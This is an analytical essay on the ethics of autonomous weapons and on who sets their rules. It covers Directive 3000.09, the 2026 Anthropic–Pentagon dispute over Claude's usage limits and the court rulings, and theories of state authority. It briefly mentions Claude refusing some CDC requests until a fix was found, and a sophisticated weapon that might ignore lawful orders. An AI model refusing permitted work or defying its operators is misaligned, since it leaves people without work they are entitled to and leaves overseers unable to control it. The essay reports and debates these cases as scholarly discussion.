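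The comparison with older weapons is also a problem for Koch. An artillery shell isn't aware of anything, but the gunner knows there are people where it will land. An officer who sends an autonomous drone to an enemy trench knows this too. To condemn the drone and accept the shell, Koch would have to require awareness at the moment something selects the individual victim. A landmine fails that requirement, and so does a cruise missile aimed at a barracks, since nobody selects the individuals inside.

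Sparrow faced this difficulty in *Robots and Respect*, where he built on Nagel's idea that hostility is a relation between persons. He conceded that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the relation holds between the officer who deploys it and the people it kills. That officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow therefore appealed to convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. He thinks public hostility to killer robots suggests that people regard death by robot as disrespectful in the same way. In a response also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves call Sparrow's distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

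Sparrow acknowledges that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons would like, though he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. The argument also depends on how people happen to feel about the weapons. Using the weapons would no longer express contempt if people grew used to them, as most have to cruise missiles.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a practical problem in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armies to prefer drones that can switch between remote control and autonomy, which would leave outsiders unable to tell whether a particular death had violated anyone's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught, but he thinks hidden violations are a strange basis for regulating war.

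Zając thinks one dignity argument survives, the argument from mercy. A soldier can spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill, while a machine will carry out its orders. But mercy often puts other people at risk. When the Confederate army fled Richmond in 1865, General Grant could not bring himself to turn his artillery on it, and his own men had to fight the same troops for another week. This risk is a good reason for human soldiers to show mercy sparingly, but a much weaker one for an army of machines, which has fewer lives of its own to protect.

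Mercy matters especially when the enemy is a child. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes a patrol in Afghanistan that found a child of about six acting as a lookout for the Taliban. The soldiers never seriously considered shooting, although the child's reports could have led to an attack on them. Zając grants that a machine might have fired, but says that commanders could order machines to capture children or leave them alone. Such orders would settle questions of mercy in advance, so they would protect only the people someone thought to include.

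Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity but are not unique in this. She still wants a ban. She is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot understand a situation well enough to tell civilians from fighters, which is an objection to how the weapons perform.

### Acting for the right reasons

In their 2015 article against codifiability, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a separate objection about motives. They argued that anyone who kills in war should do it for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines lack. So even if a machine attacked exactly the people a good soldier would, it would not be acting for the right reasons. They don't claim this settles the matter, since other considerations could outweigh it.

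They support the first premise with the case of a sociopath who wants to enlist. He cares nothing for other people's lives, but he will follow the law of war perfectly. They think that sending him into combat would be morally troubling and that an autonomous weapon is like him. They also point out that the just war tradition has always required a state to go to war with the right intention, and they see no reason to ask less of the people who fight.

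Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can also support using machines. A machine that can't act for good reasons can't act out of hatred or revenge either. If most soldiers kill from bad motives, a concern with motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

Zając doubts that the example of the sociopath shows much. In real life nobody could be sure that the man would keep obeying the rules, and this probably explains most of the unease. Zając also separates the worth of an act from the merit of the person who does it. If a sniper shoots a war criminal who is about to attack a civilian, the civilian is just as safe whether the sniper acted from mercy or cruelty. People join armies for pay, adventure or family tradition, and a strict rule about motives would disqualify most of those who have fought on the right side of wars.

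When a gunner fires an artillery shell, the reasons that matter are the gunner's. Michael Robillard extends this to autonomous weapons in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, arguing that the machine makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders that people wrote beforehand. If so, the objection about the machine's reasons doesn't apply, and there is no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes, because the people who wrote the orders are responsible. This seems right for a weapon that matches shapes against a stored profile, but it is harder to accept for a trained system whose developers never wrote down any orders and might be surprised by what it does.

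### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues think earlier critics were right to object but had not found the real reason. Killing a person normally violates his rights, so something must explain why a soldier may kill an enemy without wronging him. Their explanation is a kind of contract. By taking on the role, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gains permission to attack them in return. Nobody signs anything. The idea is that accepting these terms is part of becoming a soldier, much as a tourist has to obey foreign police who act properly. The argument then has four steps:

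1. A person can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties.
2. Having duties requires an understanding of moral rules as moral, and so a grasp of what a life is worth to the person living it.
3. A machine cannot have this understanding, because it has no projects of its own and cannot fear death.
4. So soldiers have not given machines permission to kill them, and an officer cannot hand over her own permission.

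An accountant's position illustrates the last step. A client's permission to see her private papers doesn't entitle him to send them to another firm. Similarly, an officer might be free to shoot an enemy soldier herself but still wrong him by sending a machine to do it. The objection passes the deontological test because it doesn't depend on the number of lives saved. Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, also bases a prohibition on reciprocity.

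This argument accounts for long-range weapons better than the others do. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he, rather than the weapon, chooses the target, and he can think about the seriousness of what he is doing.

Critics can respond with a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is simple, it is only a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war, it must understand moral reasons, so soldiers could give it permission after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the first half but reject the second. They argue that a machine could obey the rules better than people do without understanding them, by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster.

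The reply works, but the concession is large. If simple weapons are only tools, the contract doesn't forbid a landmine or a missile that homes in on radar. It probably doesn't forbid the Zaporizhzhia drone either, and it may not forbid any of the autonomous weapons that have reportedly killed someone so far. It applies to machines advanced enough to count as choosing their victims but not advanced enough to be moral agents, and Skerker and colleagues don't say exactly where that range begins.

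The contract also has odd results. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers have not given permission to sadists who kill for pleasure. A soldier shot by such a man would therefore be wronged in a way he would not have been if the man's comrade had shot him, even if both men had followed every rule. Soldiers are also supposed to accept the contract partly because they benefit from it. If machines recognised surrender more reliably than frightened people do, a sensible soldier might prefer terms that allowed them. The reply would be that only someone who can have duties can be given permission, whatever soldiers would prefer, but the premise then needs a defence from outside the contract.

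Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to fight, which many philosophers now reject. They also acknowledge that it sets conscripts aside, although it is hard to say that someone forced into an army has accepted its terms. They aim to explain why so many people find the weapons repugnant, and for that purpose it is enough that people believe in such a contract.

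### The duty to use the less harmful weapon

Supporters of autonomous weapons can appeal to duties as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a consequentialist argument that restricting the weapons would itself be ethically problematic if they killed fewer innocent people. But a state also has duties to particular people, including the soldiers it sends to fight and the civilians it endangers.

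The argument from soldiers begins with Bradley Strawser, who later co-wrote the objection about right reasons. In 2010 he proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, which says that a state fighting justly must not expose its troops to deadly danger it could avoid. If a remotely piloted drone can do the job of a crewed aircraft, the state must use the drone. Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override this principle. Erich Riesen disagrees in his essay for the Blog of the APA. He argues that soldiers also face trauma and guilt, and that a state should spare them these too if autonomous weapons obey the law of war as reliably as piloted drones do.

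Riesen also wants to spare soldiers blame. He imagines that either one commander or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers, voting together, must decide whether to launch a strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. He prefers the panel even if both would make the same mistake, because he thinks the badness of blame, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. If badness grew with the square of the amount, for example, eleven units of blame would count as 121 for one person but only 11 if eleven people shared them equally. Autonomous weapons would spread blame in the same way, among designers, testers and regulators.

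This is the weakest part of Riesen's case. Each person's blame may not shrink when more people share it. If eleven people push a man off a cliff together, each of them is a murderer. Riesen is right that shared blame cannot make a machine careless, but it could make the people who design and launch the machine careless.

The duty to civilians is stronger than the rule that no machine may decide to kill. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* uses the idea of dignity to argue for the weapons in some cases. In its example, an officer in a just war has to capture a position. The only troops available will probably attack civilians, but she also has machines that can tell civilians from fighters very accurately. Sending the machines seems permissible, and it seems obligatory if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In the last version, she has disciplined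 troops as well, but the machines are still more accurate, and the article concludes that she should send the machines.

Even if the machines do express contempt for the enemy, the article argues that some violations of dignity are more basic than others and that protection from the more basic ones comes first. Exposing civilians to avoidable death destroys their ability to live lives of their own, which an expression of contempt does not do by itself. Heyns would presumably deny that an unlawful death is a more basic violation than being killed by a machine, and the article admits that it asserts this priority rather dogmatically.

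The atrocities example is less persuasive for a deontologist than it looks. If the martial contract is sound, sending the machines wrongs the enemy soldiers, even if it prevents other people's atrocities. The comparison between machines and undisciplined troops avoids this problem because the officer is choosing between two things she might do to civilians herself.

Riesen adds that a machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, or try to disable people instead of killing them. The engineer John Canning has proposed machines that would target weapons and leave the people holding them alive. Riesen accepts that a remotely piloted vehicle has the same advantage, so the argument supports taking soldiers out of danger but not out of the decision to kill.

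Madock goes further and imagines a war in which nobody dies. Autonomous weapons could in theory make that possible, and he argues that existing objections to them would wrongly forbid it. That may be a fair criticism of a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a rule against machines deciding to kill people would allow a battle in which machines destroyed only each other.

Sparrow answers the argument from civilians by saying that if other armies kill three civilians for every ten fighters, that doesn't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two. He also rejects an appeal to consent. Some writers report that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive ground operations. Sparrow replies that consent means little when the alternative is a worse attack. Both points are sound, but an army that is going to attack anyway still owes the people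 nearby the method least likely to kill them, whether or not they have consented.

That method may not be an autonomous weapon because, as Sharkey points out, sensors and AI that reduce civilian casualties could inform a human commander instead. For the duty-based case to hold, the machine therefore has to outperform a person who has the same sensors, the same software and the power to refuse, not just an unaided soldier. It is most likely to do so when an enemy has jammed the communications link or there are only seconds to act. Defence against incoming missiles is the clearest example, but there the machine is deciding to destroy an object rather than kill a person.

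## Who writes the rules in practice

Even a government that uses autonomous weapons only against military objects has to decide what they may do near civilians, and no single person makes that decision. For example, diplomats in Geneva wrote the oldest part of the rule "do not attack near a hospital" in 1864, when they agreed to protect military hospitals. A programmer may write the newest part as a number in a settings file. Several people between the diplomats and the programmer can also change what the weapon does without changing the rule's wording.

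### From the Geneva Conventions to a distance in metres

The treaties contain no general ban on attacks near hospitals. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids attacks on civilian hospitals and recommends that governments keep hospitals as far as possible from military targets, but it doesn't set a protected distance around them. An army may therefore shell a barracks across the road from a hospital if it takes precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The forces fighting there judge whether an attack meets those conditions.

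Each state then decides which treaties to join and how to apply them. The US Senate approved the Geneva Conventions in 1955, but the United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rules on proportionality and precautions. Congress made grave breaches of the Conventions a federal crime in the War Crimes Act of 1996. The Pentagon's lawyers publish a manual that interprets the law of war for the armed forces. Congress could set a minimum distance around hospitals by law, but it has left that to the military.

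Lawyers also examine the weapon before any commander receives it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, no outside body checks the result, and the Protocol doesn't require the state to publish it. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, which reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before the armed forces field the weapon.

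A lawyer reviewing a drone could ask whether it stores the locations of hospitals, how often it fails to recognise one and what it does when its map is out of date. She might approve it only for use outside towns. But she is reviewing the weapon and its expected uses, so she can't say whether a particular strike will be lawful.

The commander who issues the rules of engagement is usually the first person in the chain to define "near". He might forbid any attack within 500 metres of a hospital unless a general approves it. The law doesn't require that figure, and he may lower it if enemy mortar teams start firing from just inside the 500-metre limit.

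An engineer still has to decide where to measure from. Suppose a round hospital complex is 300 metres across and the map stores only its central point. A limit of 200 metres from that point protects only 50 metres beyond the outer wall. The choice of distance also has a larger effect than it may seem to, because the protected area grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a town of 20 square kilometres has ten small hospitals, far enough apart that their protected zones don't overlap. The zones would cover:

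10 × π × 0.2² ≈ 1.3 km² at 200 metres

10 × π × 0.5² ≈ 7.9 km² at 500 metres

The shorter distance bars the drone from about 6% of the town, and the longer one from about 39%. At 500 metres, the default setting largely determines whether the army can use the drone in that town, though an engineer may think of it as a margin for navigation error.

Someone must also decide how likely it must be that a building is a hospital before the rule applies. Arkin's governor gave a building no protection when its identification as a hospital was in doubt. Another designer could follow the same written rule but protect any building with even a 5% chance of being a hospital, which would save more hospitals but also shield many warehouses.

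Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions, but the directive gives no figures for them. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level. Whoever decides what is acceptable therefore decides, in effect, how many mistaken attacks the United States will tolerate, including those on hospitals.

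The people who maintain the targeting data matter as much as any of these officials. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school early in the war in Iran. The targeting data listed the school as a "military facility", reportedly because the data was old. With that label in place, even a perfectly written rule against attacking schools would not have prevented the strike.

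### Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

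The directive relies mainly on procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Reducing the distance around hospitals from 500 metres to 100 might or might not count as substantial.

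Weapons exempt from this senior review include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A drone that searches for enemy soldiers is not exempt, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Nobody has said publicly how urgent the need must be. The waiver resembles the threshold in threshold deontology, except that it suspends a procedure rather than a moral rule.

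The directive also requires any AI in these weapons to follow five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. If a drone mistakes a clinic for a warehouse, "traceable" means that the relevant staff should be able to find out why, and "governable" means that they should be able to switch the drone off. The principles cover how people should build and manage AI, but none of them names an act that a weapon must never perform. Those constraints come from the law of war.

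The directive and the principles both formally remain in force, but the administration has changed the policy around them. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section on "responsible AI", under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He ordered the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the latest public version appears to be the one from 2023.

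Trump's memorandum doesn't mention the five principles. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which overlaps with two of them, "reliable" and "governable". The 2020 principle of equity calls for steps to reduce any unintended bias, while the memorandum prohibits embedding "ideological bias". For example, a recognition system that mistook clinics for warehouses more often in poor districts would be a problem under the principle of equity, even though its bias wouldn't be ideological.

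Congress could take some of these decisions away from the department. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. It would also make some of the directive's testing requirements law. A secretary can rewrite the directive, but could not change these rules without Congress. But the bill doesn't define the human judgement it requires, so the department would probably still decide what that involves.

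### Britain and China

The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's appears in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy from June 2022, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Context-appropriate" is about as open as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", and the ministry decides what it means for each weapon. Britain's legal reviews are a treaty obligation because it ratified Additional Protocol I, whereas the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons rest on department policy, which a future secretary could change.

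China joined the Protocol in 1983 and has the same obligation. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, it proposed a category of unacceptable autonomous weapons with five basic features. They are lethal, no human controls them at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to count as unacceptable, one with an off switch falls outside the category. In the same paper, China accepts other autonomous weapons that remain under human control and comply with the law of war.

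China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who approve an autonomous weapon. Its constitution gives command of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission, and its National Defence Law puts them under the leadership of the Communist Party. An outsider can read the general principles but can't tell who would set, for example, the protected distance around a hospital. In a 2021 position paper, China also urged countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop such weapons, which implies that different bodies may write the rules in different places.

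### Anthropic's two restrictions

In all three countries, companies supply technology and the state decides how to use it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep the right to decide whether the US government could use its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms of use prohibited both purposes. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the military used the model. The Pentagon didn't treat them as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

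That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

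Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly about performance. It would no longer apply if a later version of Claude became reliable enough, so it was not an absolute rule against machines deciding to kill. But the company also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei said publicly that it "cannot in good conscience" agree. A company can hold both views, although the Pentagon could test only the claim about reliability.

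The government mainly argued that a supplier should not control military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Whether a state is entitled to make those decisions is a separate question, but generals need to know that the tools they plan around will be available.

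Under Secretary Emil Michael gave more specific reasons in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". By his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is the government's best argument, because a supplier that approves exceptions during a battle is doing part of a commander's job, whereas setting a limit in advance is rather like legislating.

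Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

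Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

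### The two rulings

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do so. Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

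Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had failed to give the company a hearing first. She also wrote that the department could still choose any supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company from retaliation for publicly arguing for a restriction, but it doesn't oblige the government to accept the restriction.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require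 a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority is right about authorship, because a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has written rules into it, whatever the contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. But every supplier trains its models,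 so replacing Anthropic gives the same power to another company. Testing each new version before use, as the department already does, addresses the problem more directly.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that includes "sabotage", must mean something deceptive and subversive, and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

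On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in place. Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

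The White House has applied the government's position to every supplier. Trump's June memorandum requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they may grant exceptions for up to a year. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, this covers companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. If that reading is right, an engineer at a drone company could still set the default distance around a hospital at 200 metres, but the company could no longer require the military to keep it.

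## What would entitle a state to write the rules

Trump's memorandum gives the American government final authority over its suppliers on how the military uses AI. This determines who controls a weapon's rules, but it doesn't show that soldiers and engineers ought to follow those rules, or that the rules are fair to the people a drone might harm.

### Power, legal authority and moral authority

A militia that captures a truckload of drones has the power to set their rules. A defence ministry also has legal authority to set them, because a constitution and statutes give it the job. A body with moral authority can also give other people a duty to comply with its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes moral authority from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them believe, perhaps wrongly,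 that it is entitled to rule.

On most accounts, the duty to obey doesn't depend on the merits of the particular order. If the ministry has moral authority, an officer who thinks 400 metres is far enough from a hospital should still keep to the ministry's 500. Legal authority alone doesn't establish such a duty. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz complains that work on responsible AI largely centres on legal compliance, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical".

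The simplest ground for a soldier's duty is consent. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* notes that volunteers have promised to do the job, presumably knowing that they might have to fight in an unjust war. A drone can't promise anything, so with an autonomous weapon, consent can ground only the duties of the people who build and launch it. A soldier's promise also doesn't take away the rights of a villager in another country, who has agreed to nothing. Theories of authority mostly explain why a state's own people should obey it. They might show that an engineer acts rightly in installing a rule, but not that the villager has any duty to put up with the result.

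### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz tries to explain what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On his account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by weighing those reasons herself.

Raz's test gives a state authority over some subjects and not others, depending on how good its judgement is. Suppose a lieutenant has ten minutes to plan a strike and wants to avoid hospitals. The ministry keeps an up-to-date list of medical sites and forbids fire within 500 metres of them. It has authority over her on this matter if she would make fewer bad decisions by following the list than by relying on her own map. It would lose that authority if it let the list fall years out of date.

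The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that nobody should defer like this, because a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) sets Wolff's argument against Raz's. A follower of Raz could reply that the lieutenant still uses her judgement when she decides that the list is more reliable than she is.

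Raz's test and Wolff's objection apply to the people around a drone, but not to the drone itself, which has no reasons of its own to act on and no autonomy to surrender. Raz's test is harder for an engineer to pass than for the lieutenant. The lieutenant can see ambulances outside an unlisted clinic and call off the strike, but the engineer has to decide months earlier whether the ministry's rule will do better than the judgement of everyone who might otherwise have been there.

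Raz's test also gives states no special standing. If the Red Cross kept a better list than the ministry, the lieutenant would have a reason to follow the Red Cross. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. That seems right, since people who lose a vote usually think the law binds them even if a committee of experts would have written a better one.

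### Democratic authorisation and honest mistakes

A state might be entitled to write the rules because its citizens chose it to, though the philosopher David Estlund thinks a fair vote isn't enough. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), he imagines citizens voting on whom to imprison, each for any reason they like. Everyone has one vote, including the defendant. The procedure is fair, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty, so the jailer has no good reason to lock up the losers.

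Suppose a court has given an embezzler 20 years for stealing $1,000. The trial was fair, but the jailer knows that anything over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the prisoner escape after five. Estlund thinks he must not, because the court made an honest and competent effort to get the answer right, and correcting its mistakes isn't the jailer's job. A soldier is in a similar position if his country has made an honest effort to fight only just wars. If the war is unjust anyway, the state, rather than the soldier, wrongs the enemy soldiers he kills.

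Estlund argues that the process has to be democratic because people reasonably disagree about who is wise enough to decide for everyone else. Catholics might suggest the Pope, for example, while John Stuart Mill preferred the educated. But elections alone don't guarantee an honest effort. Estlund lists official deception, ignorance of the relevant facts and severe limits on public debate as reasons to doubt that one was made.

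He also limits how wrong an order can be and still have authority. An order loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the state sees them, or if no reasonable person could see the facts that way. An order to give prisoners two meals a day instead of three might still bind a soldier, but an order to torture them would not.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that no institution can make it permissible to execute someone you know to be innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must either let the jailer free the embezzler or explain why the objection applies only to execution. Execution does seem different, since a court can release and compensate a prisoner but not someone who has been put to death. Estlund sets aside the chance of later exoneration, though it matters in real cases.

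Replying to Massimo Renzo in *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) claims only that his view is no more implausible than its rival. He imagines a country, Crushia, that invades its neighbour with a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight. During the war they kill or severely injure 450,000 people, an average of 0.45 per soldier. If soldiers could be killed only for posing a threat of death or injury, or for being responsible for one, the defenders could rarely shoot, because few of these conscripts are about to harm anyone at any given moment. Many people would find that hard to accept. Estlund suggests that a soldier under orders may defend the country's independence in ways that a private vigilante may not, so orders would make a moral difference. In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) also asks whether mistaken orders from a legitimate authority are binding. On Estlund's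 reading, Renzo thinks they usually are, but not when a soldier has investigated and has very good grounds for being confident that the order is unjust.

Estlund's theory applies fairly well to the people who make and use an autonomous weapon. If the ministry protects 200 metres around hospitals and justice requires 250, an engineer should probably object but still install the rule. She should refuse if the ministry wants the drone to fire on every man near a convoy. But the weapon itself cannot assess whether anyone made an honest effort, or detect that an order isn't even close to just.

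Replacing soldiers may also weaken the process that gives the state its authority. Estlund thinks a soldier's view of the war is more useful to the public than a jailer's view of a verdict, because soldiers may know things before and during a war that citizens need to hear. A country that fights mainly with drones will have fewer soldiers to tell them. Its engineers can report what the software did, but they won't have experienced the fighting firsthand.

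### Self-legislation and secret rules

For Kant, moral rules bind people because they give those rules to themselves, provided everyone could adopt them. Ulgen describes Kant's ideal community, the kingdom of ends, in which every member makes the laws and is subject to them. A weapon's rules come entirely from outside the weapon. Ulgen doubts that even a weapon that learned its own rules would have a will in Kant's sense, since it has no idea of freedom and no sense of its own worth.

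MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that to join in making laws, a machine would need goals of its own and the ability to justify its choices and learn from criticism. It would probably also need feelings, so that reaching its goals mattered to it. He thinks a machine without feelings might work out better rules for people than they could themselves, but should not get a vote, because it has no interests.

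None of this makes the rules of an ordinary weapon invalid. A traffic light also follows rules it didn't write, and nobody objects to that. The Kantian difficulty concerns the people on whom the rules are imposed, including those whom the drone may kill. They are supposed to author the rules jointly, but no ministry has asked them. They could at least be able to examine the rules and object, which is the purpose of Ulgen's condition that moral rules be "public and shareable". She adds, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that a rule must also be able to guide what other people do.

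Classified rules of engagement fail this condition if it applies to every detail. But a state can have a good reason for secrecy. If an enemy learns that drones never fire within 500 metres of a hospital, his mortar crews will set up 450 metres away, which puts the patients in danger. A government could say openly that it protects hospitals and explain why it keeps the exact distance secret. People living near the hospital would have little reason to complain.

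Other secret rules are much harder to defend. Suppose a drone attacks any car that comes within 100 metres of a checkpoint without stopping. Drivers can obey this rule only if they know about it, so keeping it secret would get people killed for no benefit. Or suppose the software counts every man of military age near a known fighter as a fighter. The government may keep that rule secret mainly because people would object to it. A reasonable version of Ulgen's condition would therefore let a government keep figures secret but not principles, and only for reasons it could state in public.

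Somebody outside the ministry, such as a court or a committee of legislators with security clearance, would still have to check the figures. That would also help to meet Estlund's standard, since voters can't correct mistakes that stay secret. This check would not give foreign civilians a say, but their governments can at least speak at the UN talks on these weapons, which Ulgen sees as one way to reach rules that everyone could share.

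### Who can refuse an order

Under customary international law, orders don't excuse a soldier who commits a war crime if he knew the act was unlawful, or if it was so plainly unlawful that he should have known. Military manuals in Britain, India and South Africa, among other countries, recognise a duty to disobey such orders. The best-known American case is Lieutenant William Calley's. His troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968. Calley said he was following orders, but a court convicted him of murder.

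A weapon has no such duty. Ulgen points out that a person can question or break a rule, whereas a machine departs from its rules only when it malfunctions or is badly programmed. Bellaby sees a dilemma. A weapon that stays within its programming carries out its operator's will, so it can't be relied on to stop him. One with real autonomy could disagree with its orders, but it might also ignore lawful ones, so no army could depend on it.

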